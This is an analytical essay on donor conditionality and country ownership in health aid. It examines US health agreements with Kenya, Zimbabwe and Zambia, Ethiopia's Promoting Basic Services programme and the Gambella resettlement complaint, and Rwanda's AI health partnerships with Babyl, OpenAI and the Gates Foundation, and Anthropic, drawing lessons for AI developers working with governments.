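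Much of this argument is persuasive, and even critics of the cuts agree that countries should pay for more of their own health care. But it supports some conditions much better than others. Co-financing and audits directly affect whether a programme will last and whether medicines reach patients. A 25-year term for data does little for either, and access to a country's minerals does nothing. The number of signatures is also weak evidence, because each government's decision to sign depended on what it would have lost by refusing.

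### Kenya: a case in court

Kenya and the United States signed their agreement on 4 December 2025. Fifteen days later, the High Court in Nairobi blocked the agreement while considering whether it was constitutional. Okiya Omtatah, a constitutional activist, argued that it threatened privacy and that Parliament should have had a role in approving it. The Katiba Institute said the need for health care could not excuse skipping parliamentary oversight.

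The Court of Appeal lifted the block on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. According to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026), the government had warned that the block threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million people, and that interrupted treatment could lead to drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. The three judges agreed that some patients might die, which no later ruling could undo. They added that if the United States redirected the money in the meantime, the government might win its appeal and have no agreement left to implement.

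The judges did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional, and the case was still open in late November. By then the American envoy, Carla Benini, was defending the agreement by saying that patient data would be anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). A clause in the agreement would be a stronger safeguard than her public assurance.

Kenya's dependence on American money weakened the court's position as well as the government's. The judges could not suspend the agreement for long without endangering patients, so Kenya is now carrying it out before a court has ruled on it. Litigation can still matter, as it did in November 2026, when the High Court ruled that the government had violated the constitution by allowing an American-backed Ebola quarantine centre without public participation, according to ABC News' *US-backed Ebola quarantine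 center violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026).

### Zimbabwe: refusal

In late 2025, Zimbabwe rejected its agreement, which offered $365 million over five years. The government objected partly to a requirement to share sensitive health data, according to *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* (Mutsaka, 2026). The information minister, Zhemu Soda, later told Parliament that the government did not know what the United States intended to do with the data. Human Rights Watch's *Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026) quotes another official, Nick Mangwana, who had warned against aid that served as a vehicle for "strategic extraction".

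In September 2026, after Zimbabwe turned down a new health agreement, the American ambassador, Pamela Tremont, announced that all American-supported health programmes in the country would close at the end of the month. The programmes had run for two decades. ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026) quotes her as saying that she respected the country's "sovereign decision". World Bank staff had often kept paying governments that broke their loan conditions, but the American threat to stop funding was real.

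Losing American aid could do great harm in Zimbabwe. Moyo (2026), in *Health Crisis Looms For Zimbabwe Following US Withdrawal Of Aid*, cites an estimate by the campaign group Health GAP that American money made up 54% of national health spending. Malaria funding alone was almost $20 million in 2025, and its loss endangers the jobs of about 8,300 health workers. Researchers project more than 75,000 new HIV infections within a year if PEPFAR withdraws completely and none of its money is replaced. This is a worst case, because the government has some money of its own.

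The harm so far is harder to measure. On 1 December the Community Working Group on Health, a Zimbabwean organisation, warned that the withdrawal had disrupted treatment for 1.3 million people, according to *1.3m at risk following HIV donor funding withdrawal* (Wadula, 2026). That figure is the number of people in the country with HIV, and the group's statement mostly describes what cuts could do. The next day the government promised to protect supplies of HIV drugs, according to *State guarantees uninterrupted HIV drug supplies* (Daily News, 2026).

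Zimbabwe has a fund for this, the AIDS Levy. About half of it pays for treatment and care and 12% for prevention, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Turns to Aids Levy to Safeguard HIV Response* (2026). But the health minister said that domestic money should complement foreign help, not replace it. The treasury is also behind on its ordinary payments. By September, the health ministry had received only 52.8% of its approved budget, according to Taruvinga (2026), in *Health sector faces funding crisis as Treasury releases just 52.8% of budget*. If payments had been spread evenly over the year, it would have received around 75% by the end of that month.

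Some of Zimbabwe's losses were not caused by its refusal. By mid-April 2026, months before the September cut-off, malaria deaths had risen to 174, from 85 in the same period of 2025. Save the Children, which helped run the country's largest malaria programme, blamed the programme's early closure in the first round of American cuts, along with heavy rain. Those cuts also hurt countries that have since signed agreements. *US funding cuts disrupt HIV prevention services across Southern Africa* (2026) relays a report from UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, that 32 wellness centres had closed in Zambia and that drop-in services had shrunk in Malawi. The harm from refusing is therefore the difference between Zimbabwe's losses and what it would have lost anyway, which no published study has yet estimated.

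An example with invented numbers shows why most governments signed. Suppose a government values the health money at 100, the data clause at minus 20 and the specimen clause at minus 30. If it could decide on each clause separately, it would reject both. If it must accept or reject the whole package, it signs, for a net gain of 50. It would still sign if the funder added a third clause that it valued at minus 40. Its signature shows only that it considers the clauses less harmful than losing the money.

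The same applies when a developer proposes new terms, perhaps on the use of patients' records, to a ministry that already relies on its AI system. The ministry's consent is better evidence of ownership if it could have refused those terms and kept the system.

### Zambia: ten months of delay

Zambia had as much reason as any country to sign its health agreement quickly, since PEPFAR paid for 84% of its HIV programme in 2024 and 1.3 million Zambians take HIV medicines. Yet it held out for ten months (Cullinan, 2026, *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*).

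Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer. According to Human Rights Watch, a leaked draft of its health agreement made the whole agreement conditional on a separate "Bilateral Compact" that the American secretary of state had proposed in November 2025. The compact is not public, but The New York Times reported that it would require major reforms in how Zambia governs minerals and other key sectors. According to a State Department memo the newspaper obtained, Washington would secure its priorities only by "demonstrating willingness to publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". PEPFAR's chief science officer, Mike Reid, resigned in protest.

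Zambia's government said in February 2026 that part of the proposed health agreement did not serve the country's interests. Zimba (2026), in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*, reports that Zambia signed on 8 October, after the United States agreed to remove the clauses on patient data and specimens. The United States will contribute $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million. Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, judged the terms better than those of Zambia's neighbours.

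The delay may have increased the money, but the reported figures are weak evidence either way. Human Rights Watch described the package in dispute in March as worth $1 billion, while Zambian officials had spoken of a total of $3.6 billion only days before signing. These figures may not cover the same things.

Zimbabwe also objected to sharing data and got nothing. One possible reason Zambia fared better is that Washington also wanted a minerals agreement with it. A complete break would have made that agreement harder to reach, so Zambia's copper both attracted the pressure and gave the government some power to resist it. A country that depends as heavily on American health money but has little that Washington wants could not expect the same result from waiting. Ghana and Namibia also rejected their proposed agreements, and Ghana is missing out on the funding, according to allAfrica's *Zambia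 Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026).

Zambia's ministers disagree about whether the health agreement was ever linked to minerals. The health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that his ministry never saw a draft that mentioned minerals or any other agreement. The foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, said that the government had successfully insisted on separating the health and minerals agreements. The leaked draft supports Haimbe's account, since it refers explicitly to the compact.

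The minerals talks continue. In June, before the health agreement was settled, Zambia and another American aid agency agreed to widen the use of a $491 million farming grant. Some of the money will now go to roads that serve a mineral export route, according to *Zambia and US Expand $491 Million Grant to Power Critical Minerals Future* (2026). Farmers will be able to use the roads too. The health agreement no longer depends on minerals, but until the two governments publish the separate minerals agreement, Zambians cannot know what the United States will ask for in it.

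## Ethiopia's basic services programme: when a government's goals are not its people's

Zambia's ministers were probably serving their patients as well as themselves when they held out for better terms on health data. In Ethiopia, however, the government and some of its citizens wanted opposite things, and donors were paying for local services through the government's budget, as advocates of ownership recommend.

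### A model programme

After a disputed election in 2005, Ethiopia's government violently suppressed the opposition, and donors stopped giving it money for general use. They still wanted to pay for teachers and nurses, so in 2006 the World Bank and other donors started Protection of Basic Services, later renamed Promoting Basic Services.

The donors' money entered the federal treasury and mixed there with Ethiopia's own revenue. The treasury divided it among the regions by formula, and the regions passed it on to districts as block grants. Each district could spend its grant on the running costs of schools, health care, farming advice, water and rural roads, in whatever proportions it chose. The government kept no separate accounts or books for the donors' money once it reached the treasury. In this programme, donors kept the promise they had made in Paris to use country systems.

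According to the German development bank KfW's *Ex post evaluation* (2018), Ethiopia's basic services programme served as a model of the Paris principles at the Busan meeting in 2011. An evaluation on the OECD's website credits the programme with supporting "strongly-owned policies", whereas earlier aid had failed to change the government's position on political and economic questions that it treated as "no-go zones".

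The third phase ran from 2012 to January 2019 and cost $11.6 billion. Ethiopia's government paid 84% of that, having paid a little under half of the second phase. Sederlof, in *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*, assessed the third phase for the World Bank's evaluation group and reported these changes:

| Measure | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary teachers who are qualified (2012 to 2018) | 53% | 83% |
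| Net enrolment in grades 5 to 8 (2012 to 2018) | 47% | 57% |
| Women receiving antenatal care (2011 to 2016) | 34% | 62% |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births (2011 to 2016) | 88 | 67 |
| Rural households with an improved water source (2011 to 2018) | 42% | 57% |

These are national trends with no comparison group, and Sederlof cautions that the health figures reflect other influences too. But a 2014 World Bank analysis found that district spending was associated with better results in education, health and farming. The programme probably saved lives, though nobody can say how many.

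### The complaint from Gambella

In 2010 the government began moving people in four regions from scattered homes into new villages, where it promised schools, clinics and wells. Services are cheaper to provide when people live close together. The government reported that it had moved 37,883 households in the western region of Gambella, about 60% of all households there, and that everyone had moved voluntarily.

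Twenty-six Anuak refugees disputed this. The Anuak are an indigenous people who farm along Gambella's rivers and in its forests. The forest farmers use a plot for several years, then leave it for seven to ten, so land that looks unused may be fallow. In their *Request for Inspection by World Bank Inspection Panel* (2012), the refugees said the authorities had driven people off fertile land just before the harvest and leased it to investors. They said the new sites had poor soil and none of the promised services. One man wrote that soldiers had beaten him and killed his brother for refusing to go.

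The complaint reached the World Bank because its programme paid the salaries of people who had carried out the resettlement. Bank staff said that they could trace the programme's money down to the districts, where it paid teachers, health workers and farming advisers. Former teachers and advisers said that officials had ordered them to make people move. One adviser described going from village to village between December and April to mobilise residents. If that took four months of his working year, a third of his salary had paid for resettlement, even though an auditor would have found every payment in order.

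Bank staff met the refugees' representatives on 14 September 2012 and told them the Bank had nothing to do with the harm. The representatives filed their complaint ten days later, and the Bank's board approved the programme's third phase the day after that.

In its early replies to the complaint, management denied that there was evidence of widespread abuses or evictions, according to *Leaked report says World Bank violated own rules in Ethiopia* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2015).

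### What the Panel examined

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from people who say that a Bank project has harmed them. The Panel judges only the Bank, asking whether staff broke its policies and whether harm followed. The Bretton Woods Project's *Ethiopia refuses Inspection Panel investigation* (2013) reports that a spokesperson for Ethiopia's prime minister called the Panel's findings "mostly fictitious" and said the government would not cooperate. The board authorised an investigation anyway, and the Panel reached Gambella.

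In a report finished in November 2014, the World Bank Inspection Panel faulted the Bank for failing to assess the risks of paying for local services while the government was moving the people who used them. The Panel singled out farming advice, which could do little for households without workable land. It also found that Gambella's audits were five years behind and that money could have been diverted, but without access to the government's financial records it could not tell whether any had been. Inclusive Development International's *Ethiopia PBS Request for Inspection* (2015), a commentary by the charity that advised the refugees, includes this part of the report.

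The Bank had a policy that might have protected the Anuak. It required free, prior and informed consultation with indigenous peoples, leading to broad support from the community. Management had not applied it in Ethiopia because the government considered it incompatible with the country's constitution. Management said it had built the policy's main features into the programme instead, an approach it called "functional equivalence". *Indigenous Peoples* (2016), the World Bank Inspection Panel's review of its past cases, reports that the Panel found no evidence of this in the project documents.

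The Panel cleared the Bank of the most serious allegations. It concluded that the programme did not cause the seizure of land or the use of force. It also decided that the Bank's resettlement policy did not apply, because the resettlement was not necessary to the programme, which had started four years earlier and served people whether they moved or not.

The Panel reached these conclusions without investigating whether the abuses had happened. In its *Inspection Panel Comments on Recent Press Coverage Regarding World Bank's Resettlement Practices* (2015), it said that abuses by a government fall outside its mandate. Eisei Kurimoto, an expert on the Anuak who had travelled to Gambella for the Panel, told ICIJ that officials "always went with armed policemen and soldiers". The Panel replied that its consultants' statements differed from its findings.

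Inclusive Development International thought the Panel had avoided the main question. The programme let each region decide how to improve services, and Gambella's written plan was the resettlement. On this reading, the resettlement was how Gambella carried out the programme, so donors could have helped pay for it even if no money was diverted.

The charity was a party to the case, but KfW, one of the programme's funders, came to a similar view. It called the programme "complicit" because the programme had financed infrastructure and administrative staff that were part of the village scheme. According to the US Treasury's *U.S. Position on the World Bank's Inspection Panel Investigation Report* (2015), the Panel had said in discussions that the Bank's failures contributed to the lack of services and the loss of livelihoods at the new sites. The Treasury complained that the Panel's written report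 did not make this clear.

Management maintained that its staff had followed the applicable policies. Human Rights Watch (2015) accused it of trying to distance the Bank from problems the Panel had confirmed. In February 2015, the board approved an action plan to support small farmers in Gambella, improve financial management and help refugees from the region. The measures the Panel lists do not include compensation or the return of land. The Bank and the government also trained 4,800 district staff to check for social and environmental risks, against an original target of 100.

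The United Kingdom had withdrawn from the programme by then, partly because of the allegations. In 2015 the Bank approved a successor, which the Oakland Institute, a campaign group, called almost identical. Sederlof later reviewed the third phase and rated it satisfactory overall. Under unintended impacts, Sederlof wrote "None noted", despite describing the Panel case a page earlier.

### Whose ownership?

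By the usual tests of ownership, the Ethiopian programme did very well. The government set the goals, managed the money through its own systems, and paid a growing share of the cost. The same deference to the government led the Bank not to apply its indigenous peoples policy, because doing so would have meant overruling the government on the meaning of its own constitution. As a result, the Anuak went without a protection that the Bank's rules would have given them.

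Gambella was too small for the problem to show up in national results. If 37,883 households were 60% of the region's total, it had about 63,000 households in a country of about 90 million people. All of those households could have ended up worse off while Ethiopia's averages for schooling and child survival kept improving.

The programme did try to give citizens a voice by paying for training in how to read a district budget and for meetings where residents could question officials. The share of people who said they had attended a budget meeting in the past year rose from 30% in 2013 to 63%. At the end, 55% of citizens said that officials had sought their views on services. Sederlof gives the starting point as zero, but KfW gives it as 52% in 2007, which would mean that almost nothing had changed. Residents who can question the budget for a new clinic also may not be able to refuse to move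 near it.

An AI developer that adapts a system to a government's wishes, as in the reported plan for an Emirati ChatGPT, takes on the same risk. It may serve national goals exactly as agreed, and some citizens may be right to fear those goals. The developer should be able to say who in the country objects to the goals, and whether those people can complain to anyone outside both the company and the government.

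Complaining can be dangerous, too. The 26 refugees asked the Panel to keep their names secret even though they had already left Ethiopia. Pastor Omot Agwa, who helped with the Panel's fieldwork, was detained from March 2015 and later charged, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Statement of the Inspection Panel Regarding the Charges Filed Against Pastor Omot* (2015).

### Giving the money to communities

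If the trouble lies with governments, donors could deal with villages directly, and many have tried. In community-driven development, a donor or a national agency gives a village a grant, and the residents choose a project and help run it. In *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of this and other kinds of local participation for the World Bank, which had put about $85 billion into such work over the previous decade.

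They found that the people who take part tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and are more often men. Spending usually reflected these local elites' preferences. Elite capture was worse in places that were poor, remote or very unequal, or where few people could read. A remote region like Gambella is therefore one of the harder places to make the remedy work.

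Mansuri and Rao also distinguished organic participation, in which people organise themselves, often against those in power, from induced participation, which a government or donor organises. Residents may come to induced meetings because money is being shared out, and the limited evidence suggested that their involvement usually fades when the project ends. Induced meetings can also produce false agreement. According to Inclusive Development International, officials arranged a forum during the Panel's visit to Gambella, at which villagers said that people were "now very happy".

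In Sierra Leone, a programme gave villages grants of about $5,000 and sent facilitators to bring women and young people into decisions. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) reported a randomised trial comparing 118 of these villages with 118 others. The grants improved local facilities and increased trade, but after the project ended, women and young people had no more say than before. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up eleven years after the programme's launch, found that the material gains had lasted and local institutions had improved modestly.

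*Exporting Democratic Practices* (Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2019) reports a trial in eastern Congo of a programme in which villages spent two years electing committees and choosing projects together. Afterwards, several hundred villages, including some that had never been in the programme, each received $1,000 to spend as they liked. The researchers found no evidence that the programme had changed how villages decided what to do with the money or how much of it their leaders kept.

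How a community makes its choice can matter, however. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, compared 250 Afghan villages that picked projects either at consultation meetings or by secret ballot. Where people voted in secret, elites had less influence and residents were more satisfied. A developer consulting a community about an AI system could likewise let people give their views in private, because a patient may be unwilling to criticise a clinic's new AI assistant in front of the doctor.

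Community grants seem a decent way to build a well or a school in a difficult place, but a poor way to change who holds power within a village. They would have done even less to limit the government's power over the village. A grant committee in Gambella could have voted for a new classroom, but it could not have stopped the regional government from relocating the pupils.

### What bypassing the state would cost

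Leaving the government out also harms citizens. When a foreign charity runs the clinic, the district council can truthfully tell a mother who complains that the clinic is not its responsibility, so it has less to answer for at the next election. If donors bypass the government for long enough, people lose the habit of demanding services from their own officials, who no longer have the means to provide them.

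Good evidence shows that higher levels of government can protect people from local abuses. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with community grants. Telling villages that government auditors were certain to come reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, while efforts to bring more residents to accountability meetings made little difference on average. Mansuri and Rao likewise concluded that local participation works best alongside a responsive state and cannot replace one. Gambella received grants but did not have comparable government audits.

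The size of the task also matters. By 2018 Ethiopia had about 401,000 qualified primary teachers, and no group of charities could have hired and paid them all.

This defence of working through the state is strongest where citizens can safely use state institutions. KfW observed that Ethiopia's ruling party controlled policy even though power was formally divided among the regions. Money that strengthened the district offices made them better at running schools, but also at relocating people against their will.

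Donors could have kept paying through the budget while making the indigenous peoples policy a condition that no government could waive. This kind of conditionality protects citizens from their government without interfering in its economic policy. But enforcing the condition would have posed the Samaritan's dilemma, because suspending Gambella's grants would have deprived households in the new villages of their teachers and nurses.

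## Rwanda's agreements with OpenAI, the Gates Foundation and Anthropic

Rwanda's government, like Ethiopia's, has long been able to set terms for its donors. In 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation picked Rwanda as the first country for Horizon 1000, a programme to bring AI to African clinics. Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with the government that year, covering health, education and public sector software. A foreign company's health service had already signed up a fifth of Rwanda's population, added AI, and closed less than two years later.

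### How Rwanda managed its donors

Rwanda's cabinet adopted an Aid Policy in 2006 under which the government would turn down aid that did not fit its priorities, carried too many conditions or would take too much effort to manage. From 2010 the government also limited most donors to three sectors each.

The limit of three sectors per donor addressed the problem that had overwhelmed officials in Tanzania. If 16 donors each worked in eight sectors, ministries would have to manage 128 relationships, compared with 48 under the limit. Some donors had to leave sectors they knew well, so the government got its way where donors wanted something else. Rwanda had done well on Fraser and Whitfield's measure of control even before the limit.

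But Rwanda could not make donors stay. In 2012 several suspended or delayed aid after United Nations investigators reported that Rwanda was backing rebels in eastern Congo, and economic growth slowed the next year. In February 2025 Rwanda itself ended Belgium's aid programme, accusing Belgium of siding with Congo, and as in Tanzania, having many donors made the loss of one easier to bear.

### Babyl's ten-year contract

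Babylon Health, a British company that offered medical consultations by phone and app, started work in Rwanda in 2016 under the name Babyl. In March 2020 it signed a ten-year partnership with the government, according to allAfrica. More than 80% of its patients were members of the public community insurance scheme.

Babyl adapted its service to a country where few people had smartphones. Patients dialled a short code on any phone, registered with their national identity number and waited for a nurse to call. If they needed a doctor, they spoke to one by phone too, and prescriptions arrived as codes by text message. At first, patients needed a phone registered in their own name. When Babyl dropped this rule in April 2021, registrations by women rose by 64%, according to *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*. This is a sales page on which Manoj Nathwani, who led work on Babyl,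 offers to build similar services elsewhere.

Babylon added AI in Rwanda in December 2021. Digital Health's *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* (2021) describes a tool that helped call-centre nurses with triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care and where they should get it. It helped the nurses ask the right questions and choose the next step. Babylon had adapted the tool to Rwanda's language, diseases, culture and health system, according to HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022).

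The World Economic Forum and a Rwandan technology policy centre tested the tool against principles for medical chatbots, looking at safety, accountability and transparency. However, the Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* presents the results as questions and answers with the company that provided the service. A supplier's answers are weaker evidence of safety than an independent comparison of the tool's decisions with those of doctors.

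By the end of 2022, Babyl had 2.8 million registered users in a country of 13.2 million, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. Nathwani's page gives the same number of users and 4.5 million consultations over seven years. That is about 1.6 consultations per user, so many may have used Babyl only once or not at all. It was still a large service for a country with few doctors.

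Babyl's parent company, Babylon, then failed. It lost $369.8 million on its operations in 2022. In August 2023 a rescue merger collapsed, and the next day the American insurer Centene, the source of nearly half of Babylon's US business, cancelled most of its contracts. In *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, Babyl's head told The EastAfrican that the Rwandan service remained open from Monday to Saturday, but a former employee said it stopped around 7 September. The contract with the government had about six and a half years left.

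### What Rwanda kept

The health ministry said at the time that it was discussing with Babyl how to continue the service. Rwanda kept the identity register, insurance schemes and health centres that Babyl had relied on, but it lost the call centre, the software and the clinicians' jobs, and some of the expertise is now for sale from London.

*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), a study by researchers at Rwandan institutions and one American university, helps to explain why nobody could simply continue Babyl's service after it closed. The researchers interviewed 192 patients, health workers and Babyl agents around 12 health centres. Babyl had reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities but operated separately from them. Health centre staff couldn't see the records of Babyl's consultations, so they didn't know what the doctor on the phone had found when a patient came to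 collect medicine, and the centres couldn't take over these patients' histories when the service closed.

The service also reached some people much more easily than others. Everyone over 50 in the study needed help to register, yet five of the 12 health centres had no Babyl agent to give it. The researchers chose participants to represent different kinds of user, so the study's percentages don't describe Rwanda as a whole. But the pattern should worry anyone planning another digital service for older people in rural areas.

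Babylon's collapse is enough to explain when Babyl closed. The study's explanation, which partly blames dependence on donors and poor integration with the health system, is not quite right. Its interviews ended in January 2023, eight months before the closure. The Gates Foundation had subsidised Babyl with $2.2 million. If this was its whole contribution, it came to about 50 cents per consultation, so most of the money must have come from insurance, patients and Babylon itself. Poor integration explains better than donor dependence why the service could not continue after Babylon collapsed.

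ICTworks blamed foreign ownership, writing that a fifth of the population lost digital health services overnight because of decisions in London boardrooms. This exaggerates the loss, since many registered users seldom called and the health centres stayed open. But the decisions were made outside Rwanda, and neither good local adaptation nor a long contract with the state could change that. A government considering an AI developer's offer should therefore ask what it would still have if the company closed next month, starting with the patients' records and the right to run the software.

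### Horizon 1000

OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced a "pilot initiative" with the Gates Foundation to support African leaders in using AI for health, beginning in Rwanda. The partners committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aimed to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. Jerving's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (2026) described the venture as "country-led" and the sum as "up to" $50 million, and reported that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are due to follow.

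That is at most $50,000 per clinic, and some of it is technology, valued at whatever price the partners set. If half the total were AI credits and staff time, each clinic would have at most $25,000 in cash for devices, internet connections, training and repairs.

More than 50 Rwandan clinics were to test the tools first, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). The partners chose Rwanda for its experience with digital health and its well-organised health system, as Capital FM reported in *Rwanda Pioneers Africa's First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation*. They said they would judge success by patient outcomes and health workers' daily experience. These are good measures, but OpenAI's announcement does not name an evaluator, a comparison group or a date for results.

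Progress since then is hard to establish. *Minister Nsanzimana and Bill Gates visit Mwulire Sector to witness healthcare transformation* (2026), from Rwanda's Ministry of Health, reports that Gates visited a Rwandan health centre with the health minister in July 2026 and met community health workers. The same week, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an article from the Kigali newspaper The New Times, still said the initiative "plans" to equip the clinics. No count of working clinics or results from any of them seem to have been published by early December. Testing medical tools slowly can be wise, but the public evidence so far consists of a budget, a target and some statements of intent.

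### The Anthropic memorandum

Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in January 2026 that the government was talking to Anthropic about a national health intelligence platform. The memorandum that followed is broader. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, listed three areas of work:

- In health, Anthropic will support the government's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and deaths of mothers and newborn babies.
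- Government software developers will get Anthropic's AI tools, training and technical support.
- In education, the memorandum formalises an agreement from 2025 on AI tools for teachers, training for public servants and AI-powered learning support.

Anthropic announced that the developers will use its AI model Claude and its programming tool Claude Code, with credits towards the cost. The education agreement included 2,000 paid Claude licences for teachers and a Claude-based learning assistant for eight African countries. Sharing one assistant among eight countries keeps costs down but makes it less likely that Rwanda's priorities determined the design.

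Both sides used the vocabulary of aid. The ministry promised "strong country ownership", and Anthropic wrote of "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced". Their announcements quote Ingabire differently. In the ministry's version, she wants AI to stay grounded in Rwanda's "context and priorities", while in Anthropic's she mentions only the context and adds health outcomes to the goals. The difference probably reflects routine editing of a press release and is not evidence of a dispute. Such carefully drafted statements are also poor evidence of who decided what.

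The announcements answer few of the questions that would settle the matter:

| Question | Horizon 1000 | Anthropic memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposed the use? | Unclear; OpenAI gives general examples such as guidelines and paperwork | The health goals are Rwanda's, but the health tools are unspecified |
| Who chose the model? | No model named, though OpenAI is a funder | Government developers get Claude; who considered alternatives is unclear |
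| Who pays after the support ends? | No answer | No answer |
| Who holds the data? | No answer | No answer |
| Who evaluates the results? | No evaluator named | No answer |
| Is the agreement itself public? | Announcement only | Announcements only |

The memorandum may contain better answers than the press release. Governments often sign a short memorandum first and settle payment and data terms in later contracts. But the press release already uses the word "ownership" without including the terms that would show what it means in practice.

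Data matter especially because Rwanda has made long commitments before, including an agreement to share health data with the United States for 25 years. An AI service in clinics could also create a new kind of record, because nurses' questions to an assistant show which illnesses they find hard to diagnose and where patients wait too long. A developer could use these questions to improve its products, and a ministry could use them to plan training. Without published terms, Rwandans cannot tell whether the developer, the ministry, both or neither will have access to them.

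### Rwanda's case for the deals

Rwanda's government has a good answer to the charge that foreign companies wrote its plans. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Ingabire said that Rwanda had worked for over two decades on technology for its own "pain points" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). Malaria accounts for about 70% of the cases that community health workers see, so she wanted a tool to help more than 60,000 of these workers diagnose it and anticipate outbreaks. She also wanted better forecasts of demand for medicines to prevent shortages, something the nurses in the clinic example would have preferred to referral letters.

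Ingabire added that AI models for Rwanda "need to be trained on our own data", a specific request that a developer might find expensive or awkward to meet. If a published contract provides for models trained on Rwandan data and lets Rwanda keep them, it will be evidence that the government got something it asked for.

Gates wrote that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, and that closing the gap would take 180 years at the present pace (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative*). But Cullinan reports that Rwanda had set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had almost done so after two. These claims are hard to reconcile if they describe the same workers. Gates may have relied on older figures, or the government may have been counting people in training.

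The discrepancy affects what the AI is for. If hiring can never catch up, the obvious purpose is to make up for missing staff, perhaps with the free AI "health advisor" that Gates wants every African to have. If the workforce is growing fast, tools that help new workers diagnose malaria make more sense. Gates and Ingabire also both want to cut paperwork, so their aims overlap. But if the pilot produces a chatbot for patients and nothing for malaria or medicine supplies, that will suggest the funders' priorities prevailed.

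Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, supports the use of AI in health but warned at Davos against tools that need "a problem to fix". He also pointed out that many African health facilities have no internet connection, and some have no electricity. Rwanda is better placed than most, with internet coverage for around 97% of its population. But the signal can be poor even in covered areas, and a Babyl agent told the researchers that rural networks needed improvement.

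Another concern is that AI will become a substitute for lost aid. Adegoke (2026) wrote in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that AI's ability to compensate for the cuts is untested. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. But its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that more efficient care through AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health, according to Bishop (2026) in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

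### When the free period ends

Free access is most valuable at the start, when a ministry doesn't yet know whether a tool will help. The difficulty comes when the credits run out. Suppose Rwanda's developers have built a set of public services on one company's model, and a rival offers a similar model for $1 million a year. Switching would cost $1.5 million for rewriting software, retraining staff and testing everything again. Over a three-year contract, that adds $500,000 a year, so the first company could charge up to $1.5 million a year before it made sense to leave.

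Even a very large buyer can end up without competing offers. The US health department got Claude for $1 under a government-wide deal that expired on 31 October 2026. It then planned to give Anthropic a contract without competitive bidding so that its staff could keep using Claude, according to *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026). The department may have liked the product, and it may have got a fair price. Rwanda would have far less money to bargain with in the same position.

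A developer can also lose the freedom to supply its model. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to shut off access immediately to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over national security concerns, according to *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5* (Whitehead, 2026). Rwandan ministries may or may not have been using these models, but the order, which a Rwandan court could not have prevented, shows that a service can stop even when its supplier is solvent and wants to continue.

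Working with both OpenAI and Anthropic gives Rwanda some protection. If one withdraws, the other may be able to take over, provided the ministry holds the records and its software can work with either model. As with donors, a second partner requires more co-ordination but makes either one easier to refuse.

Local suppliers could help too. The Rwandan company eFiche already runs an electronic records system. Global Grand Challenges' *AI-Enhanced Clinical Decision Support for Nurse-Led Health Posts in Rwanda* describes the company's project to add an AI assistant for nurses in small rural clinics. The assistant would work inside that system, so it could avoid the gap between Babyl and the health centres. It might still depend on a foreign model, but if eFiche could replace that model without moving the records, the model supplier's exit would do less damage.

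Rwanda has less choice of funders than of suppliers. The Gates Foundation subsidised Babyl, is paying for part of Horizon 1000, and founded Grand Challenges, the grant programme behind eFiche's project. It also has its own partnership with Anthropic and has pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which is meant to spread successful AI projects. The foundation may well be backing several options to find the best one, but a change in its strategy could affect all of them at once. Rwandan organisations that hope for its money also have a reason to keep their criticism mild.

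### Who in Rwanda can object

Some Rwandans have criticised the plans openly. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company that works on AI in Kinyarwanda, told the Associated Press that using AI that does not work in the language "would pose a serious barrier to effective care". His company has a commercial interest, but he is plainly right about clinics where neither nurse nor patient is comfortable in English. A translation error about a child's symptoms could also be harder to notice than an outright failure.

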